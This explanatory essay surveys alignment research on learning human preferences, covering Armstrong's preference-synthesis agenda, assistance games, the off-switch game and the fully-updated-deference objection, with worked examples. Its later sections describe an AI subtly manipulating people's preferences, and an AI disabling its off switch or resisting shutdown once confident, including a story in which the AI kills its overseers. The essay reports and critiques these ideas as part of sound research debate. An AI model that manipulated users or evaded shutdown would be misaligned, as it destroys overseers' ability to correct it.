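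The AI next has to turn these fragments into preferences that apply everywhere. It groups similar ones and extends each group, so that a fear of being mugged in an alley might become a general dislike of violence and theft. Some concepts, such as "natural", don't extend well. People who want natural products usually associate the word with health, tradition and a lack of pollution, and an AI could carry those associations into a world where "natural" no longer meant much.

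Armstrong wrote that standard machine learning should already be able to do this. Dai replied with a counterexample: Dai values positive conscious experiences, but cannot tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one. No amount of clustering would answer that question, which is a very hard problem in philosophy. Dai suggested finding out how people reason philosophically and teaching an AI to do the same.

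Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do this, but said the problem belonged in the part of the agenda on the meaning of symbols. Moving it there doesn't make it much easier, because his account of meaning relies on features that normally occur together in human experience, such as consciousness, a living body, speech and signs of pain. A computer simulation of a person might have only some of them.

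Armstrong met a simpler version of the difficulty when he applied the procedure to an imaginary robot in *Full toy model for preference learning* (October 2019). The robot sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. When purple cubes and eggs arrive, it could ignore them, count each one in proportion to its resemblance to the familiar objects, or use two spare bins for intermediate cases. All three options fit its original preferences. A purple icosahedron is halfway between the two colours, and the robot classes it with the cubes only because its fingers happen to be sensitive to sharp edges. Armstrong later worked mainly on how to extend concepts, as he explained in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022).

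### Adding the preferences up

Before an AI can add preferences, it has to put them on a common scale. Armstrong's method gives the best possible outcome a score of 1 and the average outcome a score of 0:

normalized score = (score − average) / (best − average).

If someone's outcomes average 4 and the best is 10, an outcome of 1 gets (1 − 4) / (10 − 4) = −0.5. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he had found no method with all the formal properties one would want, but that several seemed acceptable. The AI then multiplies each normalized score by the preference's weight and adds up the results:

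*U*(outcome) = Σ weight × normalized score, summed over all the preferences.

Suppose a person's preference for company has a weight of 2 and their preference for getting work done has a weight of 3. An evening with friends scores +1 on company and −1 on work, and an evening of work scores the reverse. The table adds a third evening, on which friends work in the same room, and shows what happens if the weight of work falls by half.

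| Evening | Company | Work | Total, work weighted 3 | Total, work weighted 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out with friends | +1 | −1 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 − 1.5 = +0.5 |
| Working alone | −1 | +1 | −2 + 3 = +1 | −2 + 1.5 = −0.5 |
| Working beside friends | +0.5 | +0.5 | 1 + 1.5 = +2.5 | 1 + 0.75 = +1.75 |

If only the first two evenings are available, work scores higher, at +1 to −1. The third evening scores higher than both. This illustrates why Armstrong worried less about contradictory preferences than one might expect, since few preferences are exact opposites and a weighted sum tends to find a compromise where one exists. His own example was an altruist with murderous tendencies who does charity work and plays aggressive online games.

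Armstrong made an exception for identity preferences, which concern the kind of person someone wants to be. He thought these were more fragile, so that a large gain in one might not make up for losing another. Suppose a woman wants to be both a good scientist and a good mother. One life scores 5 and 0 on these, and another scores 2 and 2. Adding the scores favours the first life, 5 to 4, but comparing the lower scores favours the second, 2 to 0. Armstrong proposed a smoothed version of the second rule, which depends mostly on the lowest score but also on the others.

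All of this depends on reasonable weights. A reader of the robot example pointed out that people answering surveys have trouble using a scale consistently when values differ by several orders of magnitude, and don't notice the problem. The reader wanted the AI to learn about such errors from other kinds of data. In the table, work beats friends only if its weight is above 2, so a person who overstates the importance of work by half could be assigned an evening of work when seeing friends would have been better.

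### Preferences about preferences

The halved weight in the table could come from a meta-preference, which is a preference about one's own preferences. The person might wish they cared less about work. If this wish is strong enough to halve the weight of work, an evening with friends scores +0.5 and an evening of work scores −0.5, although the evenings themselves haven't changed. Similarly, someone may want to eat cake now and be thin later, and also wish that their long-term aims counted for more.

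A meta-preference does not automatically override the preferences it refers to. A vague wish to live by some formal standard need not override a strong love for a particular person. Some meta-preferences concern the procedure itself, such as a philosopher's wish to give simple principles more weight. Others refer to themselves and can create loops. Armstrong dealt with most of these by ordering meta-preferences so that each can affect only those below it, and by starting from a default method that always produces an answer. He left contradictory preferences that refer to themselves as an open problem.

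In Armstrong's robot example, the meta-preferences correct a mistake that the procedure itself introduces. The robot dislikes seeing an object move along a conveyor belt towards the exit, but for blue eggs it has no preference between the belt and the floor. The procedure therefore gives the belt the same average score as everywhere else. If the belt had four squares and each step lowered the score by 1, the squares would score 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. A blue egg at the start of the belt would then count as good, which Armstrong admitted was odd. The error disappears only because he gave the robot a meta-preference for ignoring everything except the bins. A person without a suitable meta-preference would keep the odd scores.

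*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic critique from 2019, argues that acting on what people say about how to combine preferences would often be disastrous for an AI to do. Dai had raised a similar worry about an earlier sketch of the theory. Dai thought many people's meta-preferences were terrible, but would be less concerned if the AI worked from those of a philosopher such as William MacAskill. Since MacAskill wants to work out his values by doing philosophy, an AI that served him properly would have to learn to do philosophy too.

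Armstrong said that for people with bad meta-preferences, he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. For MacAskill, he expected a result that MacAskill would find understandable but rather ad hoc, and he thought that was adequate. The first answer brings the designers' judgement into the synthesis, because somebody has to decide whose meta-preferences are bad.

### How much to design by hand

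The 2019 critique also questions whether people should design so many of the parts. It draws on *The Bitter Lesson*, in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argues that methods using large amounts of computing power have usually beaten methods built on human insight. Image recognition, for example, improved when researchers stopped choosing features by hand and trained bigger models. The critique compares Armstrong's plan to drawing up plans for a dam before learning how water and concrete behave.

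Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that Sutton's lesson applies where people can check the results. Researchers know whether a program has recognized a cat or won a game, so they can find out whether their own ideas helped. But they have no list of correct human values to compare a synthesis with. An AI can't learn from more data whether it has oversimplified someone's values, so Armstrong wanted to rule out oversimplification in advance.

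This is a good reason to design the second half of the procedure by hand, but it applies less well to the first half, where predictions about rabbits and hunger can be right or wrong. Armstrong accepted something like this in November 2019. When a reader suggested that the methods used to recognize cats might also teach an AI how people think, he was willing to believe it, given the right data, but added that this would not settle what people want in situations they have never considered.

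A commenter on the critique proposed a simpler method. The AI would find every reasonable way of generalizing from what it knows about a person, construct cases where these generalizations conflict, and ask the person about those cases until it was confident. This avoids most of Armstrong's procedure. The reply was that people give unprincipled and contradictory answers about remote situations, so the AI would still need a way to handle the contradictions.

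### Why the result should be a utility function

Armstrong knew that human preferences are very far from forming a utility function. He wanted to construct one because he expected people to gain the ability to change their own minds, and thought that preferences that do not form a utility function would then drift. For example, someone whose preferences among three desserts run in a circle will stop trading once they notice, and the dessert they end up with depends on which one they were offered first. Armstrong preferred to choose a good function deliberately rather than end up with one by accident. He told the Future of Life Institute that some investment bankers had already trained themselves to maximize expected money within a certain range.

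Unlike the coherence arguments that Shah criticized, this argument does not depend on every capable AI being a maximizer, but it does assume that people without a utility function will lose value or drift. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives conditions under which that assumption is false. A person has incomplete preferences if, for example, they can't rank a career in medicine against one in music, and an extra $100 a year for either would not settle it. The paper builds on Elliott Thornley's proposal for AI systems that stay willing to shut down, and shows that an agent with incomplete preferences can still avoid choices that foreseeably leave it worse off. One simple rule would be never to accept anything worse than an option it has already refused.

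*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects that utility functions neglect values people can't measure against each other. The weights of 2 and 3 in the table imply that the person has some rate of exchange between company and work. Armstrong wanted to use the person's own rate, but if the person has none, the procedure will supply one.

Armstrong defended utility functions by arguing that they can represent almost anything, even a preference that depends on the order in which someone meets their options. A function for the rule "never lie", for example, would assign 1 to obeying and 0 to breaking it. This flexibility answers the complaint that utility functions are too simple, but it weakens the argument from stability, because such a function could also describe a person whose wishes keep drifting. The stability would have to come from fixing the function's content, which Shah had warned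 against.

A commenter on the agenda made a more technical objection. If researchers had a test of whether an AI's way of making decisions left it open to correction, they would have to translate it into a score over histories of the world to include it in a utility function. A very capable AI might exploit any error in the translation. The commenter agreed that some formal synthesis was necessary and that a utility function was one possible result, and allowed that the translation might be an essential part of keeping an AI's goals stable as it becomes more intelligent.

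### Checking for disasters

The procedure uses all of a person's preferences, including their wish to avoid catastrophes. If some combination of views on pain and autonomy seemed to imply killing everyone, a strong preference against killing everyone would push the result away from that. Armstrong also wanted people to test the procedure in complicated toy environments and have someone judge the final utility function before an AI used it.

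Armstrong distrusted methods that keep refining a person's values until they are consistent, because the result could be very far from the person's original values. He imagined a version of himself who wants to be more compassionate. At each step he extends his compassion further, until he values insects as much as humans and then rocks as much as humans. Finally he removes the humans because they damage mountains. Each new self approves of the next, so consistency alone would not stop the process. He therefore wanted the synthesis to stay close to the original preferences.

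Different reasonable choices in the procedure will still produce different functions. Armstrong hoped that they would all be acceptable. In the table, if the correct weight of work is 1.9 and the AI uses 2.1, it chooses work when friends would have been better, but the difference is only 0.2. A powerful AI could turn a small error into a much larger difference. Armstrong considered AIs that give different weights to two moral theories, one about total happiness and one about average happiness. An AI with a 50/50 mixture might create a future that would score very badly under a 45/55 mixture. He replied that a human would consider the two futures about equally good, at least once the functions included everything else people care about. He may be right, but his reply relies on an informal human judgement that the functions do not contain.

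The AI could never compute the ideal function exactly, since it involves millions of judgements that the person never made. Armstrong argued that even a poor approximation would exclude most disasters. For example, an AI might consider ending all human relationships because they sometimes cause pain. People can easily see that this conflicts with what almost everyone wants, so a very intelligent AI would see it too.

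A commenter objected that this seemed to rely on the AI's intelligence, when the synthesis was supposed to be a separate program that gives the AI its goal. Armstrong clarified that the AI would do the approximating. The commenter then asked how to get an AI to aim for what the idealized procedure would produce. Armstrong answered that its designers would give it a definition of the target, a way to connect symbols to the world, and a list of valid ways to approximate. He added that this needed more research.

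That gap is serious, because an AI's understanding of human values prevents a disaster only if the AI already has the goal of following them. Another reader pointed out that designers would also have to connect the definition to the AI's own concepts. The reader asked why designers who could do that wouldn't just point the AI at its concept of human values and leave out the partial preferences. One possible answer, suggested by Armstrong's argument about measures that disagree, is that the phrase "human values" does not pick out one thing in unfamiliar situations. Even so, much of the work, including connecting the definition to the AI's concepts, lies outside the synthesis.

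### What Armstrong left out

The procedure corrects mistakes of fact but not bad character. If someone wants to protect trees because they think trees are conscious, the AI will keep only the preference that conscious trees should be safe. If someone is cruel or bigoted and does not wish to change, their utility function will reflect that. Armstrong accepted this because he was constructing a summary of one person's preferences and did not think anyone knew how to discover the right ones. Dai, who is uncertain whether there are objective moral truths, thought this could be a terrible mistake. If one moral theory were correct, a compromise might devote only a small part of the universe's resources to it. Armstrong thought that possibility very unlikely, but said he would defer to anyone with compelling reasons for a particular theory.

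He also left out how to combine different people's functions, which he discussed in *Combining individual preference utility functions*. Adding them up could give a majority too much power over how others live. Removing every preference about other people would solve that, but would also remove the wish for others to have basic human rights. Armstrong leaned towards removing only preferences for other people to suffer or lose out, though he could not say exactly which preferences count. For example, enjoying an opponent's defeat at chess seems harmless, and wanting higher status is hard to separate from wanting others to have less.

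Moral growth does not fit the programme well either. People could still learn facts and change their behaviour, but many also want their values to develop in ways they cannot foresee. Armstrong considered building in a gradual shift towards less selfish values but decided that it "feels like a cheat", because the person would already know where their values would end up. He told the Future of Life Institute that this was a large gap in the programme.

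### Steering people towards the answer

Armstrong expected people to reject whatever function an AI gave them, largely because an AI had given it to them. He thought this preference was reasonable but that the procedure could not capture it, because it is a preference for any synthesis except the one the AI used. One remedy he suggested was for the AI to produce a first version and revise it with the person. He then wrote that if researchers were confident the function was fairly safe, perhaps "we'd want the AI to subtly manipulate the human's preferences towards it".

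A commenter asked why anyone would want the manipulation. Armstrong replied that people might insist on a slightly different function just to avoid being told what they want, and that the manipulation would compensate for this impulse. The commenter preferred to let people change their function and learn from the consequences, since people who discovered the manipulation might rebel more and trust the AI less.

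The AI could also make errors in the utility function harder to detect. Suppose it has given work a weight of 3 when the right figure is 1, so it keeps recommending evenings of work to someone who would be better off with friends. The person's complaint is the best evidence of the error. If the AI treats the complaint as contrariness and gradually makes the person care more about work, it destroys that evidence. The person then agrees with the function, and any later check of their preferences will seem to confirm it. Researchers could not rely on their earlier confidence either, because the AI would have removed their means of finding out that they were wrong.

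The suggestion also contradicts the rest of the agenda. Armstrong limited the AI to short, initial questions so that it would record people's values without changing them, and he has studied the danger that an AI would change them. In his *Heroin model*, an AI can force heroin on a person, who then seeks or avoids the drug. The AI treats the person's preferences as unchangeable facts about the past, yet it still manipulates them in practice. *Learning and manipulating learning*, which introduces a 2020 paper, warns that even an AI that starts with a range of hypotheses about someone's preferences and updates them on evidence may be able to manipulate what it learns.

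An obvious rule would be to forbid manipulation, but designers would have to define manipulation. Armstrong thought a definition might itself require a simplified version of a person's utility function. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* doubts that a clean enough definition exists. The rule would also have to allow for the unintended influence that *Constructive Alignment* describes.

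Armstrong's other remedy, revising the function together with the person, is much safer because it keeps the person's objections as evidence. But it works only if the AI continues to accept changes to the function, so the synthesis would lose some of the stability he wanted from a utility function.

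## Assistance games as a continued defence of learning human preferences

If a person objects to the result of Armstrong's synthesis, the AI can dismiss the objection as contrariness. Assistance games, which Russell and his colleagues have developed since 2016, give an AI a reason to take the objection into account. The AI tries to maximize a person's reward function without knowing what it is, so whatever the person says or does, including reaching for the off switch, is evidence about that function. This approach keeps the original project of inferring what people want.

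### A game in which only the human knows the reward

*Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes assistance games as an attempt to improve on a rather naive plan: apply inverse reinforcement learning to a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and train an AI to maximize the resulting reward function.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning to learn a reward function. The first is that a robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning might adopt the goal of having coffee itself. This is easy to fix by permanently giving the robot the goal of earning reward for the human. The second is that the method assumes people act as efficiently as they can. Someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because the robot never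 learns where the spare coffee is or what to do if somebody leaves the pot on the heating plate.

Their solution was to treat learning as a game between two players on the same side. The game has these parts:

- *S*, the possible states of the world;
- *A*<sup>H</sup> and *A*<sup>R</sup>, the actions open to the human and to the robot;
- *T*, the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions;
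- Θ, the possible reward parameters, of which the true one, θ, describes what the human wants;
- *R*(*s*, *a*<sup>H</sup>, *a*<sup>R</sup>; θ), the reward that both players receive;
- *P*<sub>0</sub>, the probabilities of each starting state and each θ, which both players know;
- γ, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

The game starts in a random state with a random θ, and only the human sees θ. At every step, both players observe the state, choose their actions, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The human "knows" θ only in the sense of acting as if they knew it. Russell compares this to how people can hear the difference between "cat" and "cut" without being able to write down the acoustic rule.

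An example from the paper shows how the game changes the human's behaviour. A person and a robot make paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each, with θ between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, the person slightly prefers paperclips. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, for a reward of 1.04, because one of each earns only 1. But a robot that began with no idea of θ would then conclude that the person likes paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each, the robot can infer that the person has little preference and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.04 on the first two items but gains 3.2 on the robot's. The rules don't require the person to teach or the robot to learn, but both do so because it raises their shared reward.

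Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the players can play optimally using only the current state and the robot's probabilities for θ. Finding the optimal strategies still takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced that computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. Researchers later renamed these models assistance games.

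Most of the later disputes arise because the definition fixes θ for the whole game and requires the true θ to be among the possibilities the robot starts with.

### Russell's three principles

Russell presented the idea to a general audience in *Human Compatible* in 2019. In Shah's summary, the book criticizes the "standard model" of AI, in which people give a machine a definite objective and judge it by how well it achieves that objective. Russell would replace this model with three principles: the machine's only objective is to realize human preferences, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* had stated an earlier version of these principles, adding that the machine learns more over time but "may never achieve complete certainty".

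This directly answers Shah's complaints that a fixed utility function gets no feedback and that an AI would have a reason to resist changes to it. In an assistance game, the AI's fixed goal is to serve the person's preferences, whatever they turn out to be, so listening when the person says it has made a mistake helps it achieve that goal.

Shah's series had also warned that an AI with several candidate utility functions maximizes their average. Russell agreed that this happens when the AI can learn nothing more about the reward, and thought it might explain why researchers had neglected this kind of uncertainty. The AI does not just maximize the average while human actions keep revealing preferences, because it can then gain by waiting, asking or watching.

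Russell's formulation also removes one motive for manipulation. An ordinary reinforcement learner scored by a person might do best by making that person give high scores. In an assistance game the scores are only evidence, so an AI that tampers with them only loses information about its goal. Changing the person's tastes doesn't help either, provided the AI has to maximize the reward function the person had originally. This would rule out the subtle manipulation Armstrong suggested. But because θ is constant, the AI would also keep serving a person's old preferences after they had changed their mind for good reasons. Assistance games therefore deal much better with an AI's mistakes about people's values than with changes in those values. The book considers learning which kinds of preference change a person would accept, but leaves this to further research.

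Russell acknowledged that the third principle demands a lot, because people are nearly always in the middle of some larger plan and most of the alternatives never occur to them. Someone writing a newsletter, for example, has not considered and rejected a career as a firefighter. Russell thought robots would need far better models of human thinking, but he expected strong commercial pressure to build them, since one domestic robot that cooked the family cat could destroy the industry. Shah agreed with the change of model but thought it sounded extremely hard to relate behaviour to preferences without any errors. People might be able to correct the errors as they appeared, but it was not obvious to him that this would be enough.

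### Learning and acting together

In 2020, Shah himself made one of the clearest cases for the approach in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, written with nine co-authors, including Russell. As he explained on the podcast TalkRL, the paper compares two designs. In reward learning, one module learns what people want, and a separate module then acts on it. In assistance, one system does both, so it can make plans that depend on what it expects to learn.

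Suppose a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. An assistant can make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask which filling she wants and finish the pie. A reward learner has to finish estimating her tastes before it starts cooking. If the three fillings are equally likely, it has a one in three chance of choosing the right one.

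An assistant can also work out which questions are worth asking. A household robot that had to learn Alice's whole reward function first might ask where she would like to hide if Martians landed, because the answer is part of her preferences. An assistant would wait to ask until a landing seemed likely. It can also learn from what Alice does and use what it learns immediately. If she starts collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl, whereas a reward learner would watch her make the whole pie and help the next time.

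Reward learning is equivalent to an assistance game in which all the communication happens before any of the action. Shah said that switching back and forth between a module that learns the reward and one that acts on it doesn't bring the same benefits as a full assistance game, because neither module plans around what the other will do.

The comparison assumes ideal agents. A real assistant would have to keep a probability for every reward function Alice might have and update them all as it watched her, which is far too much computation. Shah told TalkRL that he did not plan more technical research on these models, but would keep arguing that AI systems should reason in this way. He has said elsewhere that he would be keener on the research if advanced AI seemed likely to come from explicit planning or search. Deep learning selects a program by how it behaves in training, where many different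 programs can behave alike, and researchers don't know how to choose one that reasons like an assistant. Others are more optimistic. *AssistanceZero* (2025) presents assistance games as an alternative to the usual training of AI assistants on human feedback.

### Neither quite ambitious nor narrow

Shah's work on assistance is more consistent with his earlier retreat than it might seem. In 2018 he rejected inferring a utility function and then optimizing it forever, and reward learning has the same structure on a smaller scale. But Russell's version of the programme is hardly narrow, since his first principle covers human preferences in general and he was writing about superintelligent machines. In a 2021 interview with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Filan introduced Hadfield-Menell's field as the design of algorithms that pursue the goals of users, designers and society in general.

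The mathematics doesn't settle the question, because θ can stand for anything from a choice of pie filling to everything a person cares about. Russell's version is probably best described as setting an ambitious goal for what an AI should eventually learn, while requiring only modest knowledge before it starts to help. Ambitious value learning needs the right utility function at the outset, whereas an assistance game needs only a set of candidates that includes the right one and a correct account of how the human's behaviour depends on it. That account is the same mistake model that ambitious value learning requires.

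### When an AI should accept the off switch

An AI with a definite goal has a reason to disable its off switch because, as Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the goal would change this. The robot in the game can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a human decide whether to switch it off.

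Suppose the robot's planned action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A human who always decides correctly will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring to this person is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the human errs a fifth of the time, some good actions don't happen and some bad ones do, and deferring is worth

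0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2.

Deferring to the human is still the robot's best option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. Deferring helps because the human's decision carries information the robot lacks. If the off switch instead worked at random and allowed half of all actions, deferring would be worth −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

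The result weakens as the human becomes less reliable. The paper gives the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Because the car has a clear idea of what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

People tend to make fewer mistakes when more depends on the decision. The paper models this by setting the chance that the human allows an action of value *U* at 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*U*/β</sup>), where a larger β means a less rational human. If β is set so that the human wrongly blocks the +10 action 20% of the time, they wrongly allow the −20 action only about 6% of the time. Deferring is then worth about 4.3 instead of 3.2.

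Exaggerating a robot's uncertainty about human preferences to keep it deferential makes it less useful, because it will have trouble choosing what to propose. An overconfident robot, however, will be hard to correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers need to get the uncertainty right, and that this becomes harder as the robot has more options.

### An AI that has learned enough to stop deferring

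The robot's uncertainty shrinks as it learns. The table shows what happens if it becomes 99% confident that the same action is worth +10.

| Option | 60% confident | 99% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | 9.7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | 6 | 9.9 |
| Defer to a human who errs a fifth of the time | 3.2 | 7.9 |

The robot now does better by acting than by consulting the fallible human. With these numbers, it stops deferring once it is about 89% confident. At 99% confidence, it defers only to someone who is wrong less than about 2% of the time. Assuming that people are more careful when the stakes are high hardly helps, because nearly all the loss now comes from the human blocking good actions.

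If the robot's 99% estimate is accurate, the human is better off on average when it acts. But the robot may be confident and wrong. If the action is really worth −20, the human would have had an 80% chance of stopping it, but the robot acts without letting them intervene.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, generalized the objection and called it the problem of fully updated deference. Once an AI has learned all it expects to learn about its goal, it maximizes the average of the remaining candidate goals and has the same reason to resist shutdown as an AI whose goal was fixed from the start. A sufficiently intelligent AI would foresee this, and can therefore have a reason to avoid shutdown even while it is still very uncertain, so that it can finish learning and act later.

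In the first version of the example, deferring to the fallible human at 60% confidence was worth 3.2. Suppose the robot can instead disable the switch, do nothing harmful for a while, and study people until its own judgement is wrong only 5% of the time. If studying people does not reduce the payoff, this is worth 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 20 = 5.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues anticipated this. In their model the robot learns only from the human's decision about the switch, and they wrote that a robot with other sources of information might have a reason to disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

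The AI defers to people because their choices reflect what it is trying to achieve, which means it can also learn from those choices. Making it believe that it can learn nothing from watching people would remove its reason to defer, so this wouldn't solve the problem.

Scott Alexander explained the argument with coloured paperclips in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). (CHAI is Russell's research centre at Berkeley.) He imagined an AI whose designers had partly succeeded, so that it wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It guesses blue, and the humans try to switch it off. They point out that if it lets them, they will fill the universe with good things, probably including a lot of their favourite colour. The AI asks what that colour is. They say red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips. The AI was uncertain and consulted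 people, but only about the colour, which was the one thing its designers had left open.

### Russell's replies and what they leave open

Alexander published Russell's objections to his essay alongside Yudkowsky's answers. Alexander had written that nobody knew how to make modern AI systems play assistance games. Russell replied that AI doesn't have to rely on deep learning alone, and that AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, also uses old-fashioned search. Yudkowsky granted that researchers can train such systems to pursue simple goals in artificial environments, but said they don't know how to make one pursue goals about things in the outside world.

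Russell also rejected the complaint that a rule for learning values only moves the difficulty up a level. He argued that if someone asks for the square root of a trillion-digit number, an algorithm with a proof that it works is a great advance on a guess. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is probably much simpler than the preferences themselves. But nobody has a rule they can show to be correct, and he argued that if the rule is wrong, the AI will not let anyone fix it. *Is CIRL a promising agenda* discusses a similar complaint from Richard Ngo, that specifying a rule that ends up at a desirable goal is just another way of specifying a desirable goal.

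Russell held that the AI lets the human decide whether to switch it off unless it is already certain what the human will decide. That is true for the perfect human in the table but not for the fallible one. He also thought the paperclip story depended on an absurd prior that gives zero probability to everything except a few colours of paperclip. A slightly wrong prior would matter much less. If the AI's best candidate utility function gave people 99.9% of what the true one would, they would probably still be far better off than without the AI. Yudkowsky expected any rule that people can currently state to end up much further from human values than that.

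Alexander thought the crux was whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct. *Human Compatible* proposes that the AI should never assign zero probability to any hypothesis, and should add more complicated ones when the simple ones explain the evidence badly. Shah thought this could work in principle, but that it might take too much computation and did not clearly allow for changing preferences.

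This proposal deals with the paperclip case but not with the result that Armstrong and Mindermann proved. Evidence changes the relative odds of two hypotheses only if they predict it differently:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence | first) / P(evidence | second).

If two explanations predict a person's behaviour equally well, observing that behaviour doesn't change their relative odds. An AI that starts out treating the wrong explanation as a thousand times more likely than the right one will still do so after a billion observations. To learn the right values, the AI therefore needs both a non-zero initial probability for the right explanation and a model of people's mistakes good enough for their words and actions to count as evidence against the wrong values.

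Shah replied that the needed accuracy may not be so hard to reach. By the time an AI has nothing left to learn, it should know that people dislike being killed and like being happy, unless something is badly wrong with its assumptions. An AI that disabled its off switch and then did nothing until it understood its mistake would hardly be a catastrophe. He has also pointed out that such an AI could take great care. If it had a billion years in which to do good, spending a thousand of them on one question would use a millionth of the total, which is worthwhile for anything better than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the result. He compared an AI that ignores a shutdown order to loving parents who stay alive even though their toddler, in a rage, wishes them dead.

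These are good reasons to expect a well-designed assistant to act well, but people want an off switch mainly in case the design is bad. Ryan Carey had made this point in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, which Shah summarized. Shutdown is a last resort when other safety measures fail, so it should not depend on the AI having correct beliefs about the reward. Christiano explained the disagreement similarly. Many researchers who worry about fully updated deference already expect designers to get the prior or the mistake model wrong. They hoped that with corrigibility they would not have to get these right, and the argument shows that uncertainty about the goal does not remove that need. The argument is a strong objection to relying on uncertainty for control, but a much weaker one to using assistance games to learn what people want.

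More recent papers are similarly divided. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats human override as a disadvantage to an AI whatever its goal, calls assistance games the strongest reply to its own thesis, because an AI that is uncertain in the right way benefits when people can correct it, though this benefit shrinks if the AI is overconfident or the human is irrational. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defends the approach and argues that people have no incentive to lie to an AI that is trying to serve them. It leaves open whether a real AI would update on human preferences as the theory requires, and warns that an AI may misread people's tastes if it ignores how their beliefs about the world differ from its own. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that the AI assumes a person has a utility function and is uncertain only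 about which one.

Russell has continued the programme, most recently co-authoring *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. In that paper's model, the human's preference can change from one round to the next, so the assistant always has something left to learn.

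## What assistance-game research has shown since 2018

An AI in an assistance game can learn what a person wants only if it has a good enough model of how that person acts. Early work studied an easy version of this task. There were usually about ten or fewer possible goals, and the human was a simulation that already knew the right one. Researchers have since relaxed each of these restrictions, but in separate studies.

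### People who are still learning what they like

The original game assumes that the human knows the reward, but someone arranging a new desk often has to try several layouts to find out what suits them. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this with a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines, or "arms", without knowing how often each one pays. In the paper's version, the human asks for an arm, the robot decides which arm to pull, and the human sees what it paid. The robot sees only the requests, so it must infer from them which arm is best.

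If the human knew the best arm and erred only at random, the robot could pull whichever arm the human had requested most often. This rule can fail when the human is still learning. Suppose a familiar desk layout suits a person on 50% of days and a new one would suit them on 70%. Their first day with the new layout has a 30% chance of going badly. If it does, someone who relies only on their experience so far will go back to the old layout, and a robot that copies their most frequent choice will keep them there permanently.

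Chan and colleagues proved that the copying rule can get stuck like this. They also described a robot that avoids getting stuck by trying every option occasionally, but less and less often, and otherwise following the person's most frequent request. It eventually settles on the best option if the person most often requests whichever option has the best record so far.

They then trained robots to help five kinds of simulated learner over 50 rounds of choosing among four arms, each of which gave a reward of 1 or 0. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no help.

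| How the simulated person learns | Robot models the learning correctly | Robot assumes the person already knows the best arm |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the arm with the best record | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats a choice that paid, otherwise switches | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each arm as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours promising but uncertain arms, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
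| Plays almost perfectly | −0.71 | −1.50 |

For four of the five learners, a robot that ignored the learning was worse than no robot. The second learner plays poorly alone because it never settles on an arm. But each of its requests reveals whether the last pull earned a reward, so with the right robot it can in theory match the best possible player. How much a person's choices reveal can therefore matter more than how good those choices are.

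A wrong model of learning could also do harm. The robot trained for the first learner helped the first four learners in the table, but every robot trained for a different learner left the first one worse off. All five learners were computer programs with fixed preferences, so the experiment doesn't show which model fits real people.

### Learning people's biases instead of assuming them

A researcher who doesn't know which mistakes people make might let the AI learn them from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this idea in the grid-world experiments that Shah later described to Filan, published as *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They generated 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares held rewards or penalties, and simulated twelve kinds of people walking through them. Some gave too much weight to nearby rewards, some looked only a few steps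 ahead, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the twelve also acted partly at random.

The AI used 8,000 demonstrations to infer where the rewards were. A program then planned the best route for the inferred rewards, and the researchers measured how much of the possible true reward that route earned. An AI that assumed perfect planning earned 67% on average, and one that assumed Boltzmann rationality earned 80%. An AI that learned the person's way of planning earned about 86% when its network started as a model of a perfect planner and adjusted to the data, and about 90% when the researchers revealed the true rewards in 7,000 of the tasks.

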